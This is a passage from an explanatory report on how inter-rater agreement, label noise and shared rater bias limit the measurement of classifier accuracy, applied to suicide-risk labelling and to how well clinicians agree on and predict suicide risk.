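The yes-or-no version of the task is closer to a risk label because most of the emotions are rare. In that version, the estimated error floor averaged 2.7% with Ishida's estimator, 3.7% with a Bayesian correction and 11.2% with NSB.

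Another problem arises when the same labels supply both the floor and the test. Suppose 60% of raters would give a message one label and 40% would give it the other. One of three raters then matches the majority vote of all three 76% of the time, partly because that rater's own vote counts towards the majority. The same rater would match the majority of three other people only 53% of the time.

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, used the agreement between individual raters and the pooled ratings as an upper bound for language models. On recipe quality, the bound was a correlation of 0.65, but GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, reached 0.78, so the bound was not a true limit. Including a rater's own answer in the pooled ratings raises such a bound, but a single rater's random errors lower it, and a model need not share those errors.

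Inoshita avoids the overlap by dividing each text's raters into two groups, estimating the floor from one group and scoring the classifier against the other. This leaves even fewer labels for estimating the floor, only two when a text has three raters.

Inoshita then divided each estimated floor by the classifier's error rate to get the share of error that no model could remove. The shares ranged from 0.38 to 1.03. A true floor cannot give a share above 1, so Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that the estimated floor is too high or that test labels have leaked into training. The lowest share came from the plug-in method after a correction for raters' random mistakes. In a simulation with similar numbers of raters, that correction overestimated the mistake rate, giving 37.5% when the true rate was 21.2%. Overestimating the mistake rate lowers the estimated floor, which makes it a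 conservative minimum.

Only the claim that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions was irreducible held under the most cautious estimate, both ways of grouping the emotions, and several settings of the correction. The equivalent cautious estimates for two other classifiers were 41% on offensiveness and 36% on irony.

There is no reason to expect the 33% to apply to suicide risk, where the texts, raters and labels all differ. The width of the range is more relevant, because a risk dataset with three raters per message has the same shortage of labels. A misreading shared by all the raters would also lower the estimated floor, because a model could predict that misreading.

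### Estimating each rater's errors

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate how often each rater is wrong without any true labels, assuming each case has a true answer. In its example, five anaesthetists read standard forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. Four of them rated each form once, and the fifth rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

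The model assumes that every patient has one true category and that each rater has a fixed set of error rates for each category. It also assumes that, once the true category is given, the ratings are independent. The probability that a patient belongs to category k is then proportional to:

πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × …

Here πₖ is the share of patients in category k, and each θ is the probability that a rater gives the observed rating to a patient in that category.

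Estimating the error rates requires the true categories, and estimating those requires the error rates. Dawid and Skene's algorithm starts with a guess at the categories and then alternates between the two estimates. A smaller, invented example shows one round. Three anaesthetists, A, B and C, rate ten patients as "fit" or "unfit" for surgery. The starting guess for each patient is the share of raters who said "unfit".

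| Ratings by A, B and C | Patients | Starting probability of "unfit" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfit, unfit, unfit | 2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| unfit, unfit, fit | 2 | 66.7% | 94.6% |
| fit, fit, unfit | 1 | 33.3% | 3.5% |
| fit, fit, fit | 5 | 0% | 0.2% |

The starting probabilities add up to 3.67 unfit patients, or 36.7% of the ten. A and B each said "unfit" for 3.33 of those 3.67, which is 90.9%. C did so for 2.33, or 63.6%. Each of the three wrongly said "unfit" for 10.5% of the fit patients.

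The algorithm uses these rates to update each patient's probability of being "unfit". For the two patients on whom C dissented, the product for "unfit" is 0.367 × 0.909 × 0.909 × 0.364, or about 0.1102. The product for "fit" is 0.633 × 0.105 × 0.105 × 0.895, or about 0.0063. The probability of "unfit" is therefore 0.1102 / (0.1102 + 0.0063), or 94.6%. The next round recalculates the error rates from the new probabilities, and the process repeats until the estimates stabilise.

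In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted a Bayesian version to the real ratings. They estimated that the anaesthetist who rated the forms three times gave the correct rating to 86% of patients in the healthiest category and placed another 10% one category too high. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model assigned nearly all the probability to a single category. One of the others had a 40% chance of being in category 1 and 60% of being in category 2. Pullin and colleagues warn that fitting the model by optimisation, as Dawid and Skene did, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

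The model can reveal differences between raters that a majority vote hides. In another dataset, five dentists checked dental X-rays for decay. Pullin and colleagues estimated that four of them were very accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much more accurate on decayed teeth than on healthy ones.

Two raters are not enough to estimate all of this. Their labels form a two-by-two table, which gives three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: the share of cases at risk and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. For example, the counts for raters A and B in the first table of this report fit perfectly if A is always right and B has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and equally well if B is always right and A has 87.5% sensitivity and 75% specificity. Three raters give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough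 if the raters do better than chance, but leaves none to spare for testing the assumption of independence.

That assumption fails when raters share a bias. In the invented example, A and B may agree because they trained together and are both too strict. The algorithm would still count their agreement as evidence of accuracy and estimate C's sensitivity as the lowest of the three, even if C were right. The same problem affects the real ratings, where one anaesthetist's three readings of the same form count as separate evidence, although a person is likely to repeat their own mistakes.

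### Asking the same rater twice

Repeated readings are more useful for measuring how consistent a rater is. Suppose raters A and B disagree with each other on 20% of messages, and each gives a different answer on 8% of messages when labelling them again several weeks later. If f is the chance that a rater departs from their usual answer, the rate of self-disagreement is 2f(1 − f), so f is 4.2%. Some of the disagreement between A and B must come from these departures. Write s for the share of messages on which their usual answers differ:

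0.20 = 0.92s + 0.08(1 − s)

This gives an s of 14.3%. If both raters always gave their usual answers, the ceiling against their recorded labels would rise from 90% to 92.9%. The calculation assumes that departures from these answers are random and equally common on all messages, which is unlikely, since people waver most on borderline cases.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, handle this by grouping cases according to how divided the raters are and estimating f separately for each group. They worked with 1.8 million online comments that people had rated as toxic or not, including 100,696 repeat labels. In one of the more divided groups, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of about 0.18. The method then corrects the share p of raters who chose a label:

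corrected share = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

A 60 to 40 split among raters on a comment becomes roughly 65 to 35, so the lowest possible error on that comment falls from 40% to about 35%.

Gordon and colleagues applied the correction to a hypothetical model that always gives the majority label. On the toxic comments, its AUC would be 1 against majority labels, but it was 0.697 against individual raters' labels and 0.734 after the correction, so random inconsistency explained only a small part of the gap. Inconsistency explained more on a dataset about the credibility of news articles, where the correction raised the ceiling on accuracy from 49.1% to 62.6%. But that dataset had no repeat labels, so the researchers inferred each rater's usual answers from patterns across raters. The same method gave an AUC of 0.806 instead of 0.734 on the toxic comments, which suggests that it can attribute too much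 disagreement to inconsistency.

They also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, treating the rater's most frequent answer as their usual one. The correction closed 27.4% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy based on those usual answers.

A suicide-risk service can add repeat labels to double annotation with little extra work. If raters remember their first answers, they will look more consistent than they are. Repetition also can't expose a shared bias. A rater who always takes jokes at face value will do so again a month later, and the label will be counted as a firmly held view.

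### Comparing a model with raters when nobody knows the truth

Xu and colleagues test whether a model is more accurate than the average rater by comparing an upper limit on the raters' accuracy with a lower limit on the model's. It may be possible to answer this question even if the error floor is uncertain.

The raters' mean accuracy can be at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each rater's agreement with themselves as 100%. Two raters who agree on 80% of messages have an average agreement of 90%, so their mean accuracy is at most 94.9%. Leaving out the self-comparisons gives the lower figure of 89.4% from the previous section, which is a good approximation when there are many raters but can be slightly too low when there are two. For example, if one rater is always right and the other is right 80% of the time, they agree on 80% of messages and their mean accuracy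 is 90%, which is above 89.4%.

The model's limit is its agreement with the consensus label, and the model passes if this is higher than the raters' limit. Xu and colleagues applied the test, with the tighter limit, to language models published in 2020. One model judged whether one sentence followed from another in 10,000 pairs. It matched the consensus 91.9% of the time against a limit of 87.9%, giving 99.99% confidence that it was better than the average rater. On 1,821 sentences from film reviews, another model scored 97.1% against a limit of 93.9%, but the confidence was only 62% because the sample was smaller. By the same formula, the confidence would be below 30% for a risk model that matched the consensus on 97% of 200 messages against a limit of 89.4%.

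The test can give the wrong answer when raters and model share a bias. Suppose 20% of messages mislead 60% of raters, and raters make mistakes on only 2% of the others. The average rater is right 86.4% of the time. Two raters agree on 87.3% of messages, which gives a limit of 93.4%. A model that reproduces the majority view of a large panel would match the consensus every time and pass the test, but would be right on only 80% of messages.

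Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions. In their own experiment, raters judged which colour or shape was most common in computer-generated images, so the correct answers were known. For suicidal thinking, the nearest equivalent might be a full clinical interview with a random sample of writers who agree to one. The interview would give the clinician information that the message lacks, though a writer might still conceal suicidal thoughts.

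## Simulations of raters and models, and systems that beat rater agreement

The earlier proof shows that the best possible model scores at least as high as rater agreement, but researchers have often claimed that no model can score higher. Boguslav and Cohen quote one paper on software documents that describes average agreement as "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier".

### Where the claim comes from

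Boguslav and Cohen found no source for this claim in two literature searches in 2017, one by a language-processing researcher and one by a professional search service. None of the papers that made the claim cited any support for it.

They also looked for counterexamples. Of about 100 candidate papers, six reported a total of 20 systems that scored above rater agreement. The systems' tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes, finding heart attacks in hospital records and detecting lies in trial testimony. Median rater agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84. In a contest to build timelines from hospital notes, a few systems beat the agreement between the raters and the adjudicator, which is a harder comparison.

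Some of the other comparisons may make the models look better than they are. Boguslav and Cohen compare a model's F1 with the raters' agreement on the grounds that kappa equals F1 when chance agreement is close to zero. That is reasonable for marking phrases in a long text, where nearly every possible phrase goes unmarked, but it fails for yes-or-no risk labels. On the selected messages in the earlier example, raters A and B had a kappa of 0.60, but rater B's F1 against rater A was 0.78. A model no better than rater B would therefore seem to beat rater agreement by a wide margin.

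Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results were not due to chance, because agreement and system score had a correlation of 0.81. But they had picked only systems that scored above agreement. A task with agreement of 0.9 could be included only if its system scored above 0.9, so some correlation would appear even if every result were due to chance. The proof is a stronger reason to reject the claim than these 20 systems are.

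Later papers, university lectures and textbook slides still repeated the claim, and Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) list examples in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. *Consistency is Key* (2023) also noted that agreement "frequently serves as an upper bound" for models.

Treating rater agreement as a ceiling on accuracy can lead people to collect data they don't need or stop improving a model too early. Richie and colleagues cite a 2015 project that collected new ratings of word similarity, partly because models had already reached rater agreement on the older datasets. If agreement was not the ceiling, the older ratings might still have been useful. A suicide-risk service would make the same mistake if it stopped improving its model at 80% accuracy because its clinicians agree on 80% of messages.

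### Agreement as a limit on measurement

The claim is easier to defend as a limit on measurement. Resnik and Lin, also quoted by Boguslav and Cohen, wrote that agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". Under this version, a model could be better than the raters, but their labels could not show it.

Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation*, supports this by arguing that a model that beats a realistic simulation of a human rater may only have learned noise in the dataset. The warning is fair when the noise has a pattern, such as a mistake that all the raters make, or when developers have repeatedly tuned a model on the same test set. But a model cannot predict random errors in labels it has never seen. In the earlier example with independent errors, raters agreed on 80% of messages and a model with a true accuracy of 95% scored 84.9%.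 The labels understated the model's accuracy, but with enough messages they still showed that it was better than the raters. Foley's remedy for a worn-out dataset on controversial topics was to collect more data at the same level of agreement.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that a kappa of 0.17 between its two raters "caps everything" because nobody can validate a judge against a reference that does not exist. The raters read abstracts and labelled 90 items, including whether the research had answered a given question. One rater was a non-expert whose kappa was no higher than 0.17 with anyone, human or model. The other was a professional team, and every model agreed with it slightly more than the non-expert did. The low kappa therefore didn't cap the models' agreement with the team, though it is a good reason to distrust the labels.

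### Two simulated raters and a model

Richie and colleagues simulated two raters whose kappa was about as low. Each case had a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each rater labelled the case positive with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If x measures how worrying a message is, a rater flags a message half the time when x is 0 and about 73% of the time when x is 1. Both raters followed the same formula, so they disagreed only by chance.

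Each rater labelled half of the 1,000 training cases, and both labelled all 100 test cases. Richie and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that fits a curve of exactly this shape, and scored it against each rater's test labels. They ran the simulation 100 times. The theoretical values below come from averaging the earlier formulas over the normal distribution.

| | Rater against rater | Model against raters |
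|---|---|---|
| F1 in the simulation | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Kappa in the simulation | 0.16 | about 0.35 |
| Agreement or accuracy in theory | 58.7% | at most 67.5% |
| Kappa in theory | 0.17 | at most 0.35 |

F1 is close to accuracy, as expected, because the two labels were equally common. The model had almost reached the ceiling. It outperformed the raters because it always gave the more likely label, while a rater gives the other label 27% of the time when x is 1.

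The result was almost guaranteed, since the model had the right formula and plenty of data. Richie and colleagues accept that it may seem obvious. The result is enough to refute a claim about all models, but we can learn little from it about how often a real model will beat real clinicians.

The simulation also suggests why people believe in the ceiling. Across the 100 runs, the raters' agreement correlated with the model's score at 0.48. When the raters happened to choose the more likely labels, they matched each other and the model more often. Low agreement therefore predicts a low score, and a developer who has seen only weak models could easily mistake this relationship for a limit.

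Because the two raters were identical, they could also represent one person labelling the test cases twice. So a rater's agreement with their own earlier labels is not a ceiling on achievable accuracy either.

### When the raters win

Richie and colleagues then made the task less tidy. Their formulas combine into:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(x + mz + b))

The number b shifts a rater's threshold, and the two raters had b values of opposite sign and equal size, up to 0.5. Raising γ from 1 to 3 or 6 made the raters more consistent. A rater with no shift flags a case with x = 0.5 about 62% of the time at γ = 1 and about 95% at γ = 6. A variable z that the model did not have could also influence the raters, and its importance, m, was set to 0, 0.25 or 0.5.

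They tried every combination twice, once with a model that gave its more likely answer and once with a model that drew its answer at random from its predicted probabilities. That made 54 settings, each run 400 times. The raters had the higher F1 in only eight settings.

In the simulations, the model's lead grew as the raters' thresholds moved apart, because a model can match one of two raters on each case where they disagree with each other, as in the earlier example of two raters' recorded labels.

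In seven of the eight instances where a model scored below rater agreement, the model answered at random and lacked the hidden variable. A model that answers at random behaves much like a third rater. The model that gave its more likely answer scored below rater agreement only when the raters had identical thresholds, were at their most consistent and relied most on the hidden variable. Under the formula, those raters agree on about 88.5% of cases, while a model that uses only x can match them on about 83%.

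Richie and colleagues chose values of m that would produce both outcomes, so eight out of 54 is not an estimate of how often raters beat models in practice. Even the largest value of m made the hidden variable much less important than the visible one. If the two were equally important, the most consistent raters would agree on about 91% of cases and the best model would match them on about 74%. Clinicians who hear a caller's voice or know the caller's history could have an advantage of that size over a model that reads a transcript.

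The model beat rater agreement under one combination of conditions that Richie and colleagues consider realistic. The raters' kappa was 0.61, their thresholds differed slightly and the hidden variable had a small effect.

### Recent models compared with raters

Language models have since produced results of both kinds. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels, and a language model with an optimised prompt agreed with them on 95.7%. The two figures are directly comparable because each measures how often one source's labels match one expert's.

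*Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) gives a nearly like-for-like comparison between a language model and clinicians, who chose between pairs of replies. A single clinician matched the majority of the other clinicians 65.5% of the time, and the model matched the clinicians' majority 70.3%. On safety, however, the model agreed with individual clinicians less than they agreed with each other.

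In *What Users Cannot See*, the experts also agreed more with each other than two automated judges did with the experts' average on one quality, how soothing a chatbot's reply was. The experts had a kappa of 0.80 with each other, while the automated judges reached 0.67 and 0.72. The automated judges scored lower even though averaged ratings are usually easier to match than a single rater's.

An average can also hide large differences between raters. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three risk classes. Their kappas against the adjudicated labels ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, with a pooled value of 0.52. Five of eleven language models scored at or above the pooled value, but several models misclassified patients by two classes, which no clinician did.

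Such comparisons can easily mislead, as one on suicide risk shows. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) asked five clinicians to sort 125 computer-written journal entries into four levels of risk. It reports exact agreement of 56% between the clinicians, and of 65.6% between the clinicians' consensus and a combination of five OpenAI models, the newest from 2024, which appears to put the models almost ten points ahead.

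The two percentages must measure different things. The clinicians' kappa was 0.54, and Holley and colleagues put chance agreement with the consensus at about 30%. If chance agreement between clinicians was similar, two clinicians agreed on roughly 68% of entries, slightly more than the models achieved. The models also had the easier target of a consensus label. These results do not show that the models beat rater agreement.

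### Random label errors in simulated and real patients

A model can be more accurate than the raters and still score below its true accuracy. McHugh and colleagues measured this effect by simulating 100 patients with a disease and 100 without. They scored a good diagnostic test against the correct labels, then against the same labels with a random 5% reversed.

| Measure | Correct labels | 5% of labels wrong |
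|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.977 | 0.940 |
| Sensitivity | 0.970 | 0.929 |
| Specificity | 0.850 | 0.794 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.866 | 0.812 |

After the reversals, 95% of the patients labelled as diseased really have the disease, and the test flags 97% of them. The other 5% are healthy, and the test flags 15% of those. Sensitivity therefore drops to 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.929. The same reasoning gives 0.809 for specificity and 0.929 for AUC, which are within the simulation's margins of error.

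A fall in AUC from 0.977 to 0.940 more than doubles the distance from a perfect score. With 10% of labels wrong, even a perfect test would have an AUC of about 0.90. McHugh and colleagues conclude that a test measured at 0.89 under those conditions is statistically indistinguishable from perfect and that researchers should report it that way. This conclusion depends heavily on knowing the label error rate. If only 5% of labels were wrong, a perfect test would reach 0.95, and a test measured at 0.89 would fall short of perfect.

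The researchers in the sepsis trial discussed earlier nearly reproduced the AUC for all patients by adding random errors to the 290 undisputed diagnoses, which they assumed to be correct. They estimated the error rates from the experts' votes, counting "yes" as 1, "no" as 0 and "indeterminate" as one half. A vote of two to one therefore meant a one-in-three chance that the label was wrong. They made the same comparison for two other groups of patients.

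| Patients | Number | Estimated label error | AUC after adding errors | Actual AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis undisputed | 290 | assumed to be 0% | not applicable | 0.887 |
| Majority diagnosis | 410 | 4.8% | 0.839 | 0.852 |
| All patients, diagnosis forced | 447 | 7.5% | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| Pneumonia or similar infection | 93 | 14.4% | 0.679 | 0.67 |

The predicted and actual AUCs are close in every group, but other measures fit less well. For all 447 patients, the added errors were predicted to lower the positive predictive value from 0.509 to 0.465, but it rose to 0.538. Specificity was predicted to fall to 0.313 but was 0.347. The margins of error are wide enough that neither mismatch is conclusive.

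McHugh and colleagues argue that disputed patients are not simply harder to test, because the test did about as well on pneumonia patients about whom all three experts agreed (AUC 0.87) as on undisputed patients generally. But 41 of those 45 pneumonia patients had sepsis, leaving only four for comparison, and the margin of error ran from 0.71 to 1. Patients on whom experts agree are also probably the clearer cases. Some of the researchers worked for Immunexpress, which makes the test, and so had an interest in the explanation that favours it.

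The simulation shows that random label errors could produce a drop of the size seen in the trial, but it can't show that they did, because it assumes that the experts' errors are random. No simulation can reveal how clinicians misjudge suicide risk, because that requires studying the clinicians.

### When a shared bias raises the score

McHugh and colleagues mention that a bias shared by the test and the labels can inflate a score. They describe this as rare and leave it aside because it is usually impossible to measure.

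In a simulation, researchers can score a model against labels they know are correct. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, generated 3,000 cases with known correct labels, then introduced errors like those a human rater might make. They trained a neural network on 2,000 cases with the corrupted labels and scored it on the other 1,000, first against the corrupted labels and then against the correct ones.

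When the simulated rater made random mistakes, the network's true accuracy was higher than its measured score. When the rater overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and if agreement was low enough, its measured score was higher than its true accuracy.

The kappa below which scores became inflated depended on how well the data predicted the correct labels. It was about 0.55 when the relationship was very strong, but when the relationship was weak, scores could be inflated even at a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers treat as proof of good labels. Language in short messages may predict suicide risk only weakly, in which case a high kappa would not rule out inflated scores.

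Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disputed cases. For yes-or-no labels, a service can check which way the disagreements go. In the earlier example, rater A alone flagged 15 messages and rater B alone flagged 5. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the raters probably have different thresholds. But if both raters over-flagged equally, their disagreements would split evenly and the check would not detect the over-flagging.

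Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, calculated how a classifier's apparent accuracy depends on whether its errors match those in the reference labels. With 10% of the labels wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% had an apparent accuracy of 74% if its errors were independent of the label errors and 90% if it repeated them all, as in the earlier example from Resnick and colleagues. When 10% of cases were positive, repeating the label errors also gave it an apparent positive predictive value of 65%, compared with a true value of 31%.

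Complete overlap in errors is an extreme assumption, but partial overlap can also inflate measured accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes an example in which the reference test detects only half of all infections and never gives a false positive. A new test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 80% if the two tests miss patients independently. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, it appears to detect 96%, because the reference test excludes many of the patients the new test would miss. Raters who flag only plainly worded messages could similarly inflate a suicide-risk model's apparent sensitivity, since people who hide their distress would never count as misses.

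Evidence from dentistry suggests that shared blind spots may be common in practice. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference labels came from people reading the same images as the model. In one comparison from the review, two specialists working independently agreed on 78% of teeth. Yet in a study of human cadavers, a single digital radiograph revealed only 27% of the diseased roots that tissue samples confirmed, so readers can agree well about an image that doesn't show most of the disease.

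One family of commercial software had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was human readings of the same radiographs. In another study, which used three-dimensional scans as the reference, its sensitivity was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The choice of reference may not explain the whole difference between 92.3% and 47.9%, because the studies also differed in size, patients and design, and the first covered only 60 teeth.

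Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate the true sensitivity of a model that scores well against a reader's labels. Suppose the model flags 90% of the teeth that the reader flags and 2% of the rest, and the reader finds 27% of diseased teeth. If the model's outputs depend on disease only through what the reader would say, its true sensitivity is 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26%. A model that detects signs the reader overlooks would find more of the diseased teeth, but those extra detections would be scored as false alarms against labels from the same radiographs.

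## How far clinicians agree on suicide risk, and how often they are right

Two clinicians can agree about a patient and both miss the risk of suicide, just as two dentists can agree about a radiograph that doesn't show most of the disease. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to compare clinicians' judgements with one another and with later events.

Karver, Tarquini and Caporino measured both agreement and accuracy in *The judgment of future suicide-related behavior*. They collected risk judgements from 34 counsellors at three helplines about 45 young people, and followed the young people for six months. The counsellors' kappa was 0.56, and their judgements correctly classified 80% of the young people by whether they later showed suicide-related behaviour. Karver and colleagues had expected worse, and they suggest trying helpline training methods with other clinicians.

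The sample was small. If 80% means 36 of the 45, the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 89%. Whether 80% is good also depends on how common the behaviour was. If 20% of the young people showed it, a counsellor who rated nobody at risk would also have been right 80% of the time.

Together, the two results suggest that the counsellors shared some of their mistakes. If each counsellor gave yes-or-no answers, was right 80% of the time and made mistakes independently of the others, their kappa could not exceed 0.44. The evidence is weak because both figures are imprecise and the counsellors may have used more than two levels of risk.

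### Overall ratings of risk

In *Reliability of Suicide Risk Estimates* (Kolochowski, Kreckeler and colleagues, 2024), 256 psychotherapists and psychology students rated the suicide risk of patients in 24 written case descriptions as low, moderate, severe or extreme. Agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.44 among the psychotherapists and 0.35 among the students. AC1 is similar to kappa but falls less sharply when one category dominates.

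Participants rated the vignettes again two weeks later. The psychotherapists' agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.59, and the students' was 0.47. If the psychotherapists used the four levels about equally often, pairs of them agreed on roughly 58% of vignettes, and individuals repeated their own earlier rating on roughly 69%. Much of the disagreement between psychotherapists could therefore come from inconsistency in each person's own ratings.

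On the same assumption, extending the earlier reasoning to four labels shows that a model predicting a random psychotherapist's rating could be right at most about 75% of the time, even if it had the exact split of ratings for every vignette. This ceiling would be higher on a test set made up mostly of low-risk and extreme-risk cases, where the psychotherapists agreed most, but a service probably needs more help with the cases in between.

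Emergency staff also disagree about some patients. In *Suicide Risk Assessment in Australian Emergency Departments*, Weiland, Cotter and colleagues (2014) asked doctors and nurses whether they would admit the patient in each of five vignettes, arrange a community team review within 24 hours or send the patient to a general practitioner within a week. On the high-risk test case, 92.4% chose the most common option (95% interval 88% to 95%), compared with 58.6% (52% to 65%) on the most divisive case.

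Weiland and colleagues describe these decisions as uniform because the interval for the most common choice stayed above 50% in every case, which is a weak standard for uniformity. On the most divisive case, two randomly chosen respondents would agree no more than about 51% of the time, yet respondents' confidence was high on all five cases. Only 7.7% of the clinicians invited took part, so the results may not represent emergency staff.

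The choice of categories also affected agreement. Respondents were fairly divided over how soon someone should review the low-risk patient, but 97% would have discharged that patient. A service that merged the two discharge options would therefore get more consistent labels but lose the information about urgency.

Some of the variation comes from the clinician rather than the patient. In *Effect of Patient and Therapist Factors on Suicide Risk Assessment*, Berman, Stark and colleagues (2015) had 333 clinicians rate two vignettes. The ratings varied widely, and clinicians' relationship status and religiosity helped predict them. Two panels with the same qualifications could therefore produce different reference labels.

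Clinicians also disagree about psychiatric diagnoses. Jafari and colleagues note that kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis, in the field trials of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The helpline counsellors' 0.56 is within that range, so agreement on suicide risk isn't necessarily worse than agreement on diagnoses.

### Why structured questions produce more agreement

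Raters usually agree better when they answer narrow questions about what a patient has said or done. *Testing the psychometric properties of the risk-rescue rating scale* (Stangeland, Hanssen-Bauer and Siqveland, 2025) examined a scale that clinicians use to describe the seriousness of a past suicide attempt, including the medical danger and what the patient did to avoid or obtain rescue. Raters watched five role-played interviews on video and produced 140 sets of scores. The ICC was 0.93 for this scale and 0.94 for a well-established interview about suicidal intent.

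Raters can also agree closely when the questions are about present suicidal thoughts. In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, experts used a structured depression interview to rate simulated patients. Their ICC for suicidal thoughts was 0.88, but the 95% interval was wide (0.62 to 0.99) because there were few patients.

Two clinicians can agree that a patient attempted suicide last year, has stopped seeing friends and has just started treatment, yet still rate the patient's future risk differently. To rate that risk, each must also judge how much the attempt matters now, whether the treatment offsets it, how far ahead to look and how much danger counts as "high", and they can differ on any of these.

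The high ICCs probably exaggerate the advantage of structured questions. An ICC rises when the cases differ widely, and researchers can choose cases that range from mild to severe. Showing everyone the same video also removes a source of disagreement, since a patient may tell one interviewer something they withhold from another. An ICC of 0.93 also isn't directly comparable with a kappa of 0.56.

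Specific questions do not always produce better agreement than overall ratings. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth*, raters agreed very well on whether risk was low, moderate or high, but poorly on some of the checklist's items. Among physicians and psychologists, the ICCs for individual items ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. An item's ICC can be low even if raters seldom disagree, because the vignettes barely differ on that item. Working through the checklist first may also have made the overall ratings more consistent.

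Clear categories can help raters agree even when the judgement is complex. In *Identifying subtypes of suicidality*, raters sorted 75 emergency psychiatry cases into four types, such as suicidality that arises from psychosocial turmoil, with ICCs from 0.83 to 0.96. They were describing each patient's current condition, not predicting what the patient would do.

The screening version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale has six questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and behaviour, and fixed rules convert the answers into low, moderate or high risk. Two interviewers who record the same answers and follow the rules must therefore choose the same category. They can still disagree if they ask the questions or interpret the replies differently, or if the patient tells them different things. The US Food and Drug Administration endorsed the scale for clinical trials in 2012, but critics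 dispute its definitions and statistical properties.

It is less clear how much the scale improves agreement in ordinary use. Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues write in *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* (2026) that agreement remains limited, particularly on intermediate risk. They plan to recruit at least 500 people, from psychiatrists to members of the public, and randomly assign them to rate vignettes with or without brief training and the Columbia scale.

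Any difference in agreement between the trial's two groups could come partly from the answer format rather than the questions. One group will choose among three categories, while the other will use a nine-point scale that the researchers then divide into three. The vignettes also give both groups the same information, so the trial can't show how often two interviewers would get different answers from a real patient.

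### Predictions compared with later events

Clinicians who follow a fixed rule can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, Woodford, Spittal and colleagues combined eight evaluations in which clinicians classified patients as high or low risk without a formal scale. Most of the 22,499 predictions were for patients treated in hospital for self-harm, and follow-up lasted between one month and two years.

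| Measure | Pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 31% | 18% to 50% |
| Specificity | 85% | 75% to 92% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 21% to 23% |
| Share of low-risk patients with no later event | 89% | 86% to 92% |

Patients whom clinicians classified as high-risk were about twice as likely as the others to harm themselves or attempt suicide, so the classifications had some predictive value. But clinicians had classified most of the patients who later did so as low-risk. Woodford and colleagues conclude that such classifications are too inaccurate to use in deciding who gets care after discharge.

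Suppose 15% of a hospital's patients harm themselves again within a year, a typical rate in these studies. A clinician with the pooled sensitivity and specificity would classify 77% of patients correctly. If a second clinician with the same habits gave every patient the same label, the two would agree on every patient but still be right only 77% of the time. A service that estimated a ceiling from their labels would get 100%. That would be correct for a model that predicts the clinicians' labels, but it can't be used to judge how well any model could predict self-harm.

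Suicide deaths may be harder to predict than attempts. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites work by Randall and colleagues in which clinicians' predictions had an AUC of 0.73 for suicide attempts but only 0.55 for deaths (interval 0.36 to 0.73). The paper therefore finds little reason to think that clinicians predict better than structured assessments.

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviews the main evidence on predicting suicide, including a 2017 meta-analysis of 365 long-term studies by Franklin and colleagues. In that meta-analysis, single risk factors predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years. Clinicians normally consider several factors at once, but combinations of factors also predicted suicide poorly in a 2016 meta-analysis by Large and colleagues. Over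 about five years, 5.5% of the patients classified as high-risk died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others. Of the patients who died by suicide, 44% had not been classified as high-risk.

Missing information explains part of this. Teismann and colleagues report that about 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them. Suicidal thoughts can also intensify quickly, and in studies of suicide attempts, 11% to 17% of respondents said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. Clinicians who assess a person in any of these situations may all agree that the risk is low.

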